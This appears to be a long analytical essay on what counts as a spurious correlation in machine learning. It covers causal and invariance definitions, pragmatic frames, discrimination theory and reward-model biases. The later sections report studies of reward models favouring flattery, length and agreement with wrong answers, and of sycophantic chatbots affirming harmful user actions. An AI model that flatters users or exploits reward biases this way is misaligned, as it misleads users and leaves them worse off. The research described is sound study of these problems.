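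The argument still fails after this repair. Smoking causes both nicotine-stained fingers and lung cancer, and neither causes the other. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient's smoking still has good reason to notice the fingers, though they add little once the doctor knows how much the patient smokes. So the premise that a model should not use spurious correlations is false if "spurious" has its statistical meaning. It sounds true because in everyday speech "spurious" means "bogus". With that meaning the premise is true, but not every non-causal correlation is spurious.

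The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), begins with the statistical meaning, but its formal definition starts from a "spurious attribute" that is "non-predictive" of the label. In the ambiguous biographies, gender predicts the label perfectly, so "non-predictive" must refer to other data or to what ought to count as a prediction. The formal definition assumes that someone has already picked out the spurious attributes.

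Some evidence still supports relying on causes. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compared a model restricted by causal assumptions with an unrestricted one. The unrestricted model made smaller errors on data like its training data but larger ones when the correlations among the inputs changed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports mixed results for hospital patients. In theory, a model that uses only causes of the outcome has the best worst-case performance. But when the researchers trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones, a fuller version of the model did even better than the causes-only version. They note that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones lack.

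*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the danger with artificial data. The label is Y = 2U + Z + noise, and the model sees two features. One is U plus noise, and the other is Z plus noise in the first environment and −Z plus noise in the second. A model trained on both features in the first environment has about 18 times as much error in the second, while a model restricted to the feature for U does about equally well in both. The paper calls the feature for U "causal", but in these equations neither feature has any effect on Y. Each is a noisy measurement of a variable that does, so both correlations are spurious under the statistical definition. The feature for Z fails only because its relationship to Y changes between environments.

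### Invariance across environments

Perhaps, then, stability is what matters. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if we would not count on it to stay the same in new data. They divide the training data into environments, such as different places, times or measuring conditions. A model first extracts some representation Φ(X) from the input X, and then a classifier turns that into an answer. The result is an invariant predictor if the same classifier is the best one in every environment. For common ways of measuring error, this means that for every value h that occurs in two environments e and e′,

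E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

Whenever the model extracts h, the expected label is the same wherever the data came from. If 80% of cow photographs in one country show green pasture and 90% do in another, the link between grass and cows varies, so a model should discard it and rely on the animal's appearance.

Their own worked example shows how this definition handles diagnosis. It has three variables:

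X₁ = random, with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

We can read X₁ as exposure to a toxin, Y as the severity of the illness and X₂ as a symptom. The training environments differ only in σ². The best prediction of Y from the exposure alone is always X₁ itself. The best prediction from both is

Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ²X₂ / (σ² + 1)

and its weights change with σ². Only the exposure gives a useful invariant predictor, so the symptom has to go. Arjovsky and colleagues state the general result that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they allow if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y.

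Leaving out the symptom makes the predictions much less accurate. In the paper's two training environments, σ² is 10 and 20. We can calculate from these equations that the mean squared error is 10 and 20 when the model uses the exposure alone, and about 0.91 and 0.95 when it also uses the symptom. The instability adds little error here. Applying the best weights for σ² = 10 where σ² = 20 gives an error of 0.99 instead of 0.95.

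The symptom, X₂, counts as spurious because of the other environments that Arjovsky and colleagues allow. They count an intervention as valid if the graph stays free of loops, the expected value of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. Setting X₂ to a million meets these conditions. A doctor who relied on thermometers would do very badly if every thermometer read a million degrees, but most hospitals can rule that out. The mathematics does not settle which environments to rule out, because that depends on where the user will run the model.

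The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while the paper's method reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Using colour was clearly a mistake on this test. In an equal mix of the two training environments, however, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and the digit only 75%. Someone who expected all future images to resemble that mix would be right to use colour.

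The user also has to decide how to divide the data. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that random splits produce environments that do not differ, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance they want. No split of the ambiguous biographies would expose gender as spurious, because every nurse is a woman in every subset. Someone would have to bring in biographies from elsewhere, and would need a reason to look for male nurses. A later method, ZIN, learns the split, but *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) explains that it needs auxiliary information about the examples, which the user has to choose.

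The practical version of invariant risk minimization also has problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that it may miss natural invariances in very simple settings and then do worse than ordinary training. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which ordinary methods match or beat it, and notes that the features in such data are mostly causes of the label. A better algorithm might fix these problems, but it would not fix the problem with symptoms, which follows from the definition.

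### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

Another approach is to name one property that should not matter and leave everything else alone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call that property Z. They write X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

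f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a model that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same answer when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". The definition correctly lets a diagnostic model use fever, but only because the user has already decided that symptoms are allowed and so has not named fever as Z. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this, describing whether a dependence is spurious as "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst".

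The user must name Z and also say what stays the same when Z changes. Suppose Z is gender and the biography is of a female surgeon who treats children. If she had been a man, the pronouns would be different. Whether the text would still mention paediatrics depends on whether we imagine the man choosing the same specialty. An invariant classifier may use the specialty only if we hold it fixed. Theorists of discrimination face the same choice when they separate proxies from resolving variables, which are variables through which they accept an influence of gender.

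Veitch and colleagues give an example in which invariance discards useful evidence. A model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model invariant to sentiment can't use that extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting where the model will run. They prove that the best counterfactually invariant model is not always the best choice, even for someone who cares only about worst-case performance.

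Nobody can observe the text that someone would have written in other circumstances, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that ordinary data can test. For a classifier of biographies, with gender as Z and profession as Y, there are two main cases:

- If the profession causes the text, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y. Among people in the same job, the model's answers have the same distribution for men and women.
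- If the text causes the label, and an unseen common cause links the label to gender, f(X) must be independent of Z. The answers have the same distribution for men and women overall.

These conditions usually conflict. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of the nurses are women. A perfect classifier of profession meets the condition that applies when the profession causes the text, but fails the other condition. An analyst therefore has to know the causal direction before choosing which condition to enforce.

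### "Spielberg" and "not"

Both kinds of invariance treat a spurious feature as something a model should ignore. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that this is wrong for many features that researchers call spurious. In the review "Spielberg's new film is not good", replacing the director's name leaves the review negative, but replacing "not" with "very" makes it positive. A model can't understand the sentence without the word "not", even though it shouldn't answer "negative" every time the word appears.

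They express the difference with two probabilities. Let xᵢ be the feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text and y the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the text would have if we set the feature to xᵢ. The probability of necessity is

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

This is the chance that the label would change if we took away a feature that is present. The probability of sufficiency is

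PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label y. Joshi and colleagues average PS and the probability of necessity over contexts, and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. "Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because many favourable reviews would stay favourable if a "not" were added somewhere.

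Both words are spurious under this definition, but only one is safe to delete. Joshi and colleagues tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used a form of concept removal to erase two features from the activations: a planted "!!", which has nothing to do with the meaning, and the number of words the two sentences share, which is often necessary for the answer. Erasing the punctuation made little difference to accuracy in the worst-affected group, while erasing the overlap lowered it sharply. This may be the most useful result in the causal literature for anyone about to ablate a latent, because it shows that a feature can mislead a model when used alone and still be part of the right answer.

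Joshi and colleagues admit that context can change the effect of almost any word, which would make every feature in language at least slightly spurious under this definition. They suggest treating a feature as legitimate if its sufficiency is high, so someone has to choose the threshold. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies what probes actually detect, instead treats a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Under that rule, "not" is legitimate in our review. "The movie is brilliant" would be spurious if added to a page of other praise, because it is not necessary for a positive label there, even though it is close to sufficient.

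Estimating these probabilities also takes human work. A language model can generate replacement words, but a person has to read each altered text and decide what its label would now be. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a check that takes less work and is run before generating any altered texts. It uses real examples that contain the suspect cue but don't have the label associated with it. If the model predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the feature goes on to further tests. In the ambiguous biographies, those examples would be professors referred to as "she", and there are none. The check could work in ordinary data, but it might also flag the word "nurse" in the biography of a professor of nursing. It measures how much a model relies on a cue, and people still have to decide whether the cue is a good one.

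The definition also has trouble with diagnosis. Bringing down a fever with a drug does not cure influenza, and giving a healthy person a fever does not infect them. Fever's necessity and sufficiency are therefore both zero, which puts it in the same category as "Spielberg". The same is true of "RN" if the label is the person's actual job, since deleting the letters does not change that job. The definition works for film reviews because the label is a reader's judgment, which the words do cause.

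Whether an image causes its label can depend on what the label records. In an imaginary dialogue at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student argues that labelling images is a causal problem, because people look at the pixels and then write the label. The other replies that an X-ray may be labelled with a biopsy result. In that case the tumour causes both the image and the label. A white patch on the X-ray is therefore a cause of the label if the label is a radiologist's opinion, but only a symptom of the tumour if the label is the biopsy result.

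### Are all single-word correlations spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious features without a causal graph. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. With two possible labels, P(y | xᵢ) should therefore be 0.5 for every word xᵢ. For example, the word "amazing" on its own should not predict whether a review is positive, because it might follow "not" or be sarcastic.

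They blame such correlations on how people collect data. Suppose that whenever a collector comes across a negative review containing "amazing", there is a probability r that the collector throws it out and draws another. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the share is 67% instead of 50%. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at 67% and only makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test each word by calculating how many standard errors its share of a label is from an even split. At a threshold of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times has to reach 75% to fail the test, but a word that occurs 10,000 times fails at 52.5%. Large datasets therefore contain many spurious words, including "for" and "to" in one well-known collection of sentence pairs.

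Models pick up on these correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on that collection and gave it single words with no context. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for words with the weakest. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

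In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that this definition groups together words that should be treated differently. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "The pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. But it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't affect the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

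Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that neither definition implies the other. In one version, half the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and the share of positive sentences is (1 + α)/2 for pizza and (1 − α)/2 for sushi. If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. Swapping one dish for the other doesn't change the sentiment, so the word predicts the label without affecting it. The reverse happens if "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are all equally common. Half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't", so no single word predicts the label. Every one of these words passes the test of Gardner and colleagues, yet changing any one of them reverses the sentiment.

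Data this evenly balanced almost never occurs. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, and that researchers should worry about words like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not change the label, unlike "amazing". This seems right for sorting real reviews. Gardner and colleagues agree that using "amazing" helps with accurate classification, and call it a red herring only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their standard is reasonable for designing a hard test of understanding, but it would be a bad guide to ablation, because it would also require removing "RN" and "tenure".

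Their definition also requires deciding what counts as a single feature, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The problem is worse for latents, because one latent might respond to the word "good" and another to the whole phrase "not good". Eisenstein's alternative requires a causal model of the task, and Eisenstein argues that nobody can meaningfully define spuriousness without such knowledge.

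### What an analyst can get wrong

The table applies these definitions to two words in the biographies. The label is the person's actual job, and the data includes some male nurses.

| A feature is spurious if | "She" | "RN" |
|---|---|---|
| it does not cause the label | Spurious | Spurious |
| only chance or a common cause links it to the label | Spurious | Legitimate |
| its link to the label varies across environments | Spurious if women's share of nursing varies | Spurious if the habit of writing it varies |
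| it changes when gender alone changes | Spurious | Legitimate if the person keeps the same job |
| adding it would not produce the label | Spurious | Spurious |
| it is a single word that predicts the label | Spurious | Spurious |

The definitions mostly give the same result for "she" but different results for "RN", which hardly anyone would want to remove. Without further instructions, several of them don't distinguish the feature that people object to from the best evidence in the text.

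A realist about spuriousness can reasonably reply that although people use the word for several different things, as the table shows, none of those things is a matter of opinion. Once we choose a definition, draw the graph, and say which environments matter and what stays fixed, whether a given feature is spurious is a fact that an analyst can get wrong.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support this. They trained models to predict from the text of Amazon reviews whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". Here the product causes the text. They wanted the models to ignore sentiment, so they added a training penalty that enforced one of the two conditions above, then tested whether swapping positive and negative adjectives in the reviews changed the predictions. The penalty that matched the true graph made the models less sensitive to the swaps, while the penalty for the opposite graph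 made them more sensitive. An analyst who had drawn the arrow backwards would therefore have increased the model's reliance on sentiment while trying to reduce it.

They saw a milder version of this in artificial data, where they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry irrelevant information. The matching penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. The other penalty got no lower than 2.8%, and where it made predictions stable, accuracy fell a lot. Experts also make mistakes about graphs. Joshi and colleagues, for example, thank a colleague in their acknowledgements for pointing out an error in their first causal model.

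The realist's answer works best for the arrows in the graph, because whether the moon moves the tides does not depend on anyone's purposes. But Bell and Wang observe that the graph behind a real dataset is almost always unknown, and the public may disagree about causes as much as about values. The choice of environments is partly a prediction about where people will use a model and partly a decision about where they should. The data do not determine which property to call Z or what to hold fixed when it changes.

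Suppose hospital A takes in most of a region's pneumonia patients. The hospital's name is then evidence that a patient has pneumonia, because the disease affects where the ambulance goes. A tool used only to sort next month's patients at the region's hospitals could reasonably use the name, but a tool sold to hospitals elsewhere could not, even though the causal graph of the original data is the same in both cases.

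## Judging features by the purpose of the model

The two hospital tools differ only in what people want them for. Bell and Wang surveyed how machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" and found that most who call a feature spurious seem to be judging whether it suits the model's purpose.

### What 287 papers mean by "spurious"

They searched the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200 of these, kept 49, and added 16 often-cited papers from the bibliographies. Both read all 65, noted how each paper justified calling a correlation spurious, and compared notes until they agreed on a list of categories. They then applied the list to the other 513 papers, looking for reasons that did not fit. This added 222 relevant papers, for a total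 of 287, and four categories were enough to cover the reasons given.

Bell and Wang call the categories "pragmatic frames". They are the grounds on which researchers object to a correlation.

| Ground | Papers | A model should use only correlations that | Someone must first specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 126 (44%) | hold in unseen data | the future data |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task | the task |
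| Harm | 80 (28%) | are not socially or ethically harmful | which harms count |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a human would use for the same task | which humans, and how they do it |

Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The counts add up to more than 287 because many papers appeal to several grounds.

The counts measure how researchers justify their concern, which is not exactly how they define the word. Bell and Wang note that researchers occasionally define the term explicitly but more often leave it loosely defined and mention a ground as motivation, so a paper in the "harm" row may never have proposed harm as a definition. The counts also don't show whether researchers who appeal to different grounds would disagree about any particular feature.

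Some researchers conflate two reasons for calling a feature spurious. Ye and colleagues describe background, texture and secondary objects as "non-essential" features, which concerns relevance. They then explain that such features are known as spurious because they tend to change when the data shift, which concerns generalisation. The two reasons need separate arguments, because an irrelevant feature can be stable and a relevant one can be unstable.

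### What each ground leaves open

Generalisation depends on which new data researchers choose for testing the model, even though it sounds like the most objective ground for calling a feature spurious. If a correlation had to hold in every possible dataset, every correlation would be spurious, since we can always imagine data in which it breaks. Papers often ask for "natural" shifts or "real world scenarios", but these terms don't narrow the choice of data much. For example, a model could work on photographs from another city and fail on photographs from another continent.

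Whether a feature is relevant depends on how the task is defined, and the list of labels often defines it without anyone noticing. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a tench. The photograph can have only one label, and the available classes include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels showing the fish are relevant. The photographer would probably have described the picture as a person proud of a catch, in which case the person matters at least as much as the fish.

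Judging features by how human-like they are requires deciding which humans set the standard. Most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some important findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere. Developers may also not want a human standard. A company that hopes to diagnose cancer better than doctors do has little reason to restrict its model to the evidence doctors use.

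An image generator may return mostly women when asked for "a nurse" and mostly men when asked for "a CEO". Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, so the model has learned an accurate and stable correlation. People could still criticise the pictures as harmful because they reinforce stereotypes. Whether this criticism is right depends partly on whether the pictures should show the world as it is or as it could be. Researchers also disagree about whether using a protected attribute is always objectionable or only when it hurts somebody.

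### Four features on four grounds

The table applies the grounds to four features that researchers have worried about. The answers are for the most ordinary use of each model.

| Feature and label | Fails on future data | Irrelevant to the task | Unlike human reasoning | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal marker on an X-ray, for pneumonia | At other hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if patients go undiagnosed |
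| Gender, for hair colour | If more of the men are blond | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Texture, for type of object | On sketches | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Identity terms, for toxic comments | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The marker comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the model responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Its position varied slightly between hospitals, so the model could again use the hospital as a shortcut. In a tool meant for other hospitals, the marker is spurious on all four grounds, but the grounds call for different tests. A trial at a fourth hospital would test generalisation, while a count of missed patients would measure harm. If the tool were used only at the original three hospitals and their pneumonia rates stayed steady,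 the marker would pass the generalisation test, but a radiologist would still think it absurd to rely on it.

The hair colour example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 95% of the blond people are women. Models trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to cause significant harm, and the correlation will hold in similar photographs. The best reason to remove the gender feature is relevance, because the label records only hair colour, which is visible in the photographs.

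People who agree about the marker disagree about texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on textures such as fur and skin. A year later they argued that this fails to capture object recognition as people understand it, because people rely mainly on shape. Ye and colleagues count texture as non-essential. Under Singla and Feizi's rule about location, however, an elephant's skin would be a core feature because it is part of the elephant. Texture generalises well to new photographs but badly to drawings, so someone building an app for children's drawings would have a reason to ablate it, while someone sorting pictures from wildlife cameras would not.

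Identity terms are the hardest of the four. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. A moderation model that relies on it will pass an ordinary test of generalisation but will penalise people who mention a group innocently. Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that detection systems often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic, which could lead platforms to censor ordinary posts by LGBTQ people.

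Only harm clearly counts as a reason to remove the feature. To tell whether a comment attacks a group, a human moderator also needs to know whom it is about, but wouldn't remove it just for naming a group. Like "not" in a film review, a group's name is misleading by itself but sometimes necessary in context. An inspector who ablated the feature entirely would remove the necessary use along with the misleading one.

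### Predictive features that people cannot see

An inspector can argue about texture because everyone can see it, but classifiers also use some features that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the classifier labels it "cat".

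Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such alterations contain real information. They altered every image in a training set and gave each one the label that the alteration had produced, so the dog was labelled "cat" even though it still looked like a dog to a person. A new classifier trained on these images did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. It could have learned to recognise real cats only from the faint pattern added to the dogs, so that pattern must also occur in photographs of real cats and help to predict the label.

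These features generalise to new photographs from the same source but fail the test of human-likeness completely. Nobody can say whether they are relevant, because nobody knows what they are. They also carry a risk, since an attacker can exploit them. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such features are real patterns in the world or artefacts of how models process data. He points out that even an artefact can be informative. For example, lens flare comes from the way light interacts with a camera, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun is.

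Removing every feature that people can't interpret would discard some good evidence, but keeping them all would mean relying on features that nobody has judged. For a low-stakes photo sorter, the accuracy they add may be reason enough to keep them. For a medical tool, someone would first want to know whether the pattern a feature detects comes from the tissue or the scanner. Inspecting the images that activate the feature most strongly would not help if people can't see the pattern in any of them.

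### When the label is what people prefer

A diagnosis or a hair colour is a fact apart from anyone's approval. When companies train chatbots, approval is often the label. People compare two answers, R₁ and R₂, to the same question Q, and developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict their choices:

P(people prefer R₁ to R₂) = σ(r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the chatbot becomes long-winded.

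People rate longer answers more highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote it. None of the other 11 features they measured was as strongly associated with the ratings.

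Part of this looks like a real preference. Half the answers were 57 words or shorter, so there was often room for more content. An automatic count of requests in written comments, which missed most of them, found that at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, and Chen and colleagues measured that perception, not whether the answers were correct, so some people may have been rewarding the appearance of thoroughness.

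An experiment can separate the two better than ratings can. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three judgments per pair. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They disagreed least on list formatting, because people liked the lists too.

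Bharadwaj and colleagues say an ideal model would favour each feature about as often as people do, and their measurement treated a feature as spurious only where models favoured it more than people did. But they retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always loses, as if the feature were bad in every case. After retraining, average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, although it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had favoured lists no more than people did, and flattery less.

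Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid this confusion by saying exactly what they want. Their target is "not global length neutrality". They want a reward model not to prefer a wrong answer to a right one because of length. They took school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers, and had a language model pad correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. The average difference between the activations for padded and unpadded solutions gave a direction p, which they removed from each activation h:

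h′ = h − (p · h)p

Before the removal, an older reward model gave higher scores to padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Removing the direction reduced both faults. When the edited models picked the best of 64 solutions to each new problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the right trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

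Fein and colleagues also tested five reward models for agreeableness, using questions that each model could get right unaided. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user was right, the models scored agreement higher in 60% to nearly 100% of cases. With the same treatment, Fein and colleagues could not reduce the wrongful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems. An inspector could not sensibly call a latent for "agrees with the user" spurious or core without knowing whether the user is right.

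Advice about personal conflicts is harder still, because people often like agreement that doesn't help them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. According to the technology news site The Decoder, users consistently preferred the sycophantic models.

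If a reward model's purpose is to predict which answer people will choose, agreeableness is a core feature. It is relevant to the task, it should still predict new ratings from similar people, and a person guessing the choice would use it too. If the purpose is to train a chatbot that gives good advice, the same feature rewards answers that leave people worse off. Developers use the same model for both purposes, so they can't determine whether agreeableness is spurious by checking how well the model predicts ratings.

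Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a formal definition that takes this into account. Let R be the true reward, meaning how good an answer to prompt x really is, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be features such as length and confidence. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | x, all features except φᵢ]

does not depend on φᵢ. Once we know the prompt and the other features, in other words, length tells us nothing more about how good the answer is. The definition is precise, but it takes R as given. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of human choices, so a spurious feature may be impossible to distinguish from a relevant one using preference data alone.

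They also show why R matters when judging a fix. When they penalised length while training a small chatbot, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The fix worked if judged by length, but it left a user who wanted correct answers worse off.

### Does spuriousness depend on intent?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

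1. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training data perfectly.
2. Developers want a particular one, but they have only a loose idea of it and can't write it down in full.
3. They call a correlation spurious when the model uses it and the function they wanted would not.
4. So whether a correlation is spurious depends on what developers or users intend, and is rarely a property of the data alone.

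The argument is right that spuriousness can't be determined from a dataset alone, as the ambiguous biographies showed. But it doesn't follow that nobody can be wrong about which features are spurious, as "in the eye of the beholder" suggests. For example, whether a coat is warm enough depends on where its owner is going, but a person who takes a raincoat to the South Pole has still made a mistake.

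A stated purpose and a known place of use settle many of the cases above. If other hospitals will use the tool, the marker has to be removed. If users will upload drawings, a classifier that relies on texture will fail on them. Even with toxic comments, a platform that wants to remove abuse and leave everything else alone has to count removing an innocent post containing "lesbian" as an error. But that purpose doesn't determine how many such errors the platform should accept to catch one more abusive comment, so some disagreement remains.

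A written purpose can also show that the labels are wrong. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed under the guidance of a constitution, Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Anyone can compare the two and see that something went wrong, without consulting their own values. The paper suggests constraining the signs of the weights so that a feature the constitution discourages can't increase the reward.

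Disagreement among labellers is also weaker evidence than it seems that spuriousness is relative. Two radiologists can disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, even though the patient either has it or doesn't. Bell and Wang's survey shows that researchers give different reasons for calling a feature spurious, but different reasons can support the same answer, as they do for the marker.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe several kinds of disagreement in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between pairs of answers in seven preference datasets, had a language model describe the latents, and measured how well each one predicted people's choices. Jokes and an informal tone made an answer more popular on Reddit but less popular in two datasets collected for training chatbots. Specifying where the chatbot will be used mostly resolves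 that conflict. In another dataset, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred the reverse. Neither group seems mistaken, and Movva and colleagues suggest giving each user the format they like.

Movva and colleagues treated a third preference differently. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. They called these votes misaligned and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The latents for refusals and for paragraphs both predict votes, but the votes don't show that a preference about paragraphs is a matter of taste while one against refusals is an error. The researchers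 made that distinction, with good reason, since a chatbot's answer to a harmful request can affect people other than the voter.

The view that spuriousness depends on intent has a different problem when a model affects third parties. Amazon once built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on past résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked women's résumés down. If "spurious" only means "unintended", the feature behind this would not be spurious at a company that wanted to hire mostly men. We could accept that and say that using the feature would still be wrong. Or we could say that a feature is also spurious when using it violates standards that developers don't get to set. The 80 papers that appeal to harm make more sense on the second reading, but we would then have to say which influences of gender on a decision are wrong.

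## Proxies and permitted influences in theories of discrimination

Gender can influence a hiring decision in several ways. An employer might turn women away, mark down graduates of a women's college, or require a qualification that fewer women have. Most people object to turning women away, but many accept requiring the qualification if the job needs it.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of variable that a protected attribute influences. A resolving variable is influenced "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory", while a proxy should not affect the decision. They admit that a proxy is at first just a descendant of the attribute, meaning a variable it affects directly or indirectly, "that we choose to label as a proxy". In practice, they expect people to choose something observable that correlates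 strongly with the attribute, such as a name. A resolving variable is also a descendant of the attribute, so the causal graph does not show which variables are resolving and which are proxies.

In practice, it helps to distinguish an attribute such as sex or race from its proxies because proxies are easier to change in an experiment. Suppose an employer rejects a pregnant woman. Kilbertus (2021) asks in the doctoral thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* what it would mean for her to have been a man. She might have been male from birth, or the employer might only have taken her for a man, and it is unclear whether the man would be pregnant. It is much simpler to change a proxy such as the name on an application. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in 2004 and found that employers called back applicants with typically white names considerably more often than those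 with typically African American names.

### Department choice at Berkeley

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the gap disappeared when statisticians compared men and women within each department, and that women sometimes did slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant, such as those in the humanities and social sciences.

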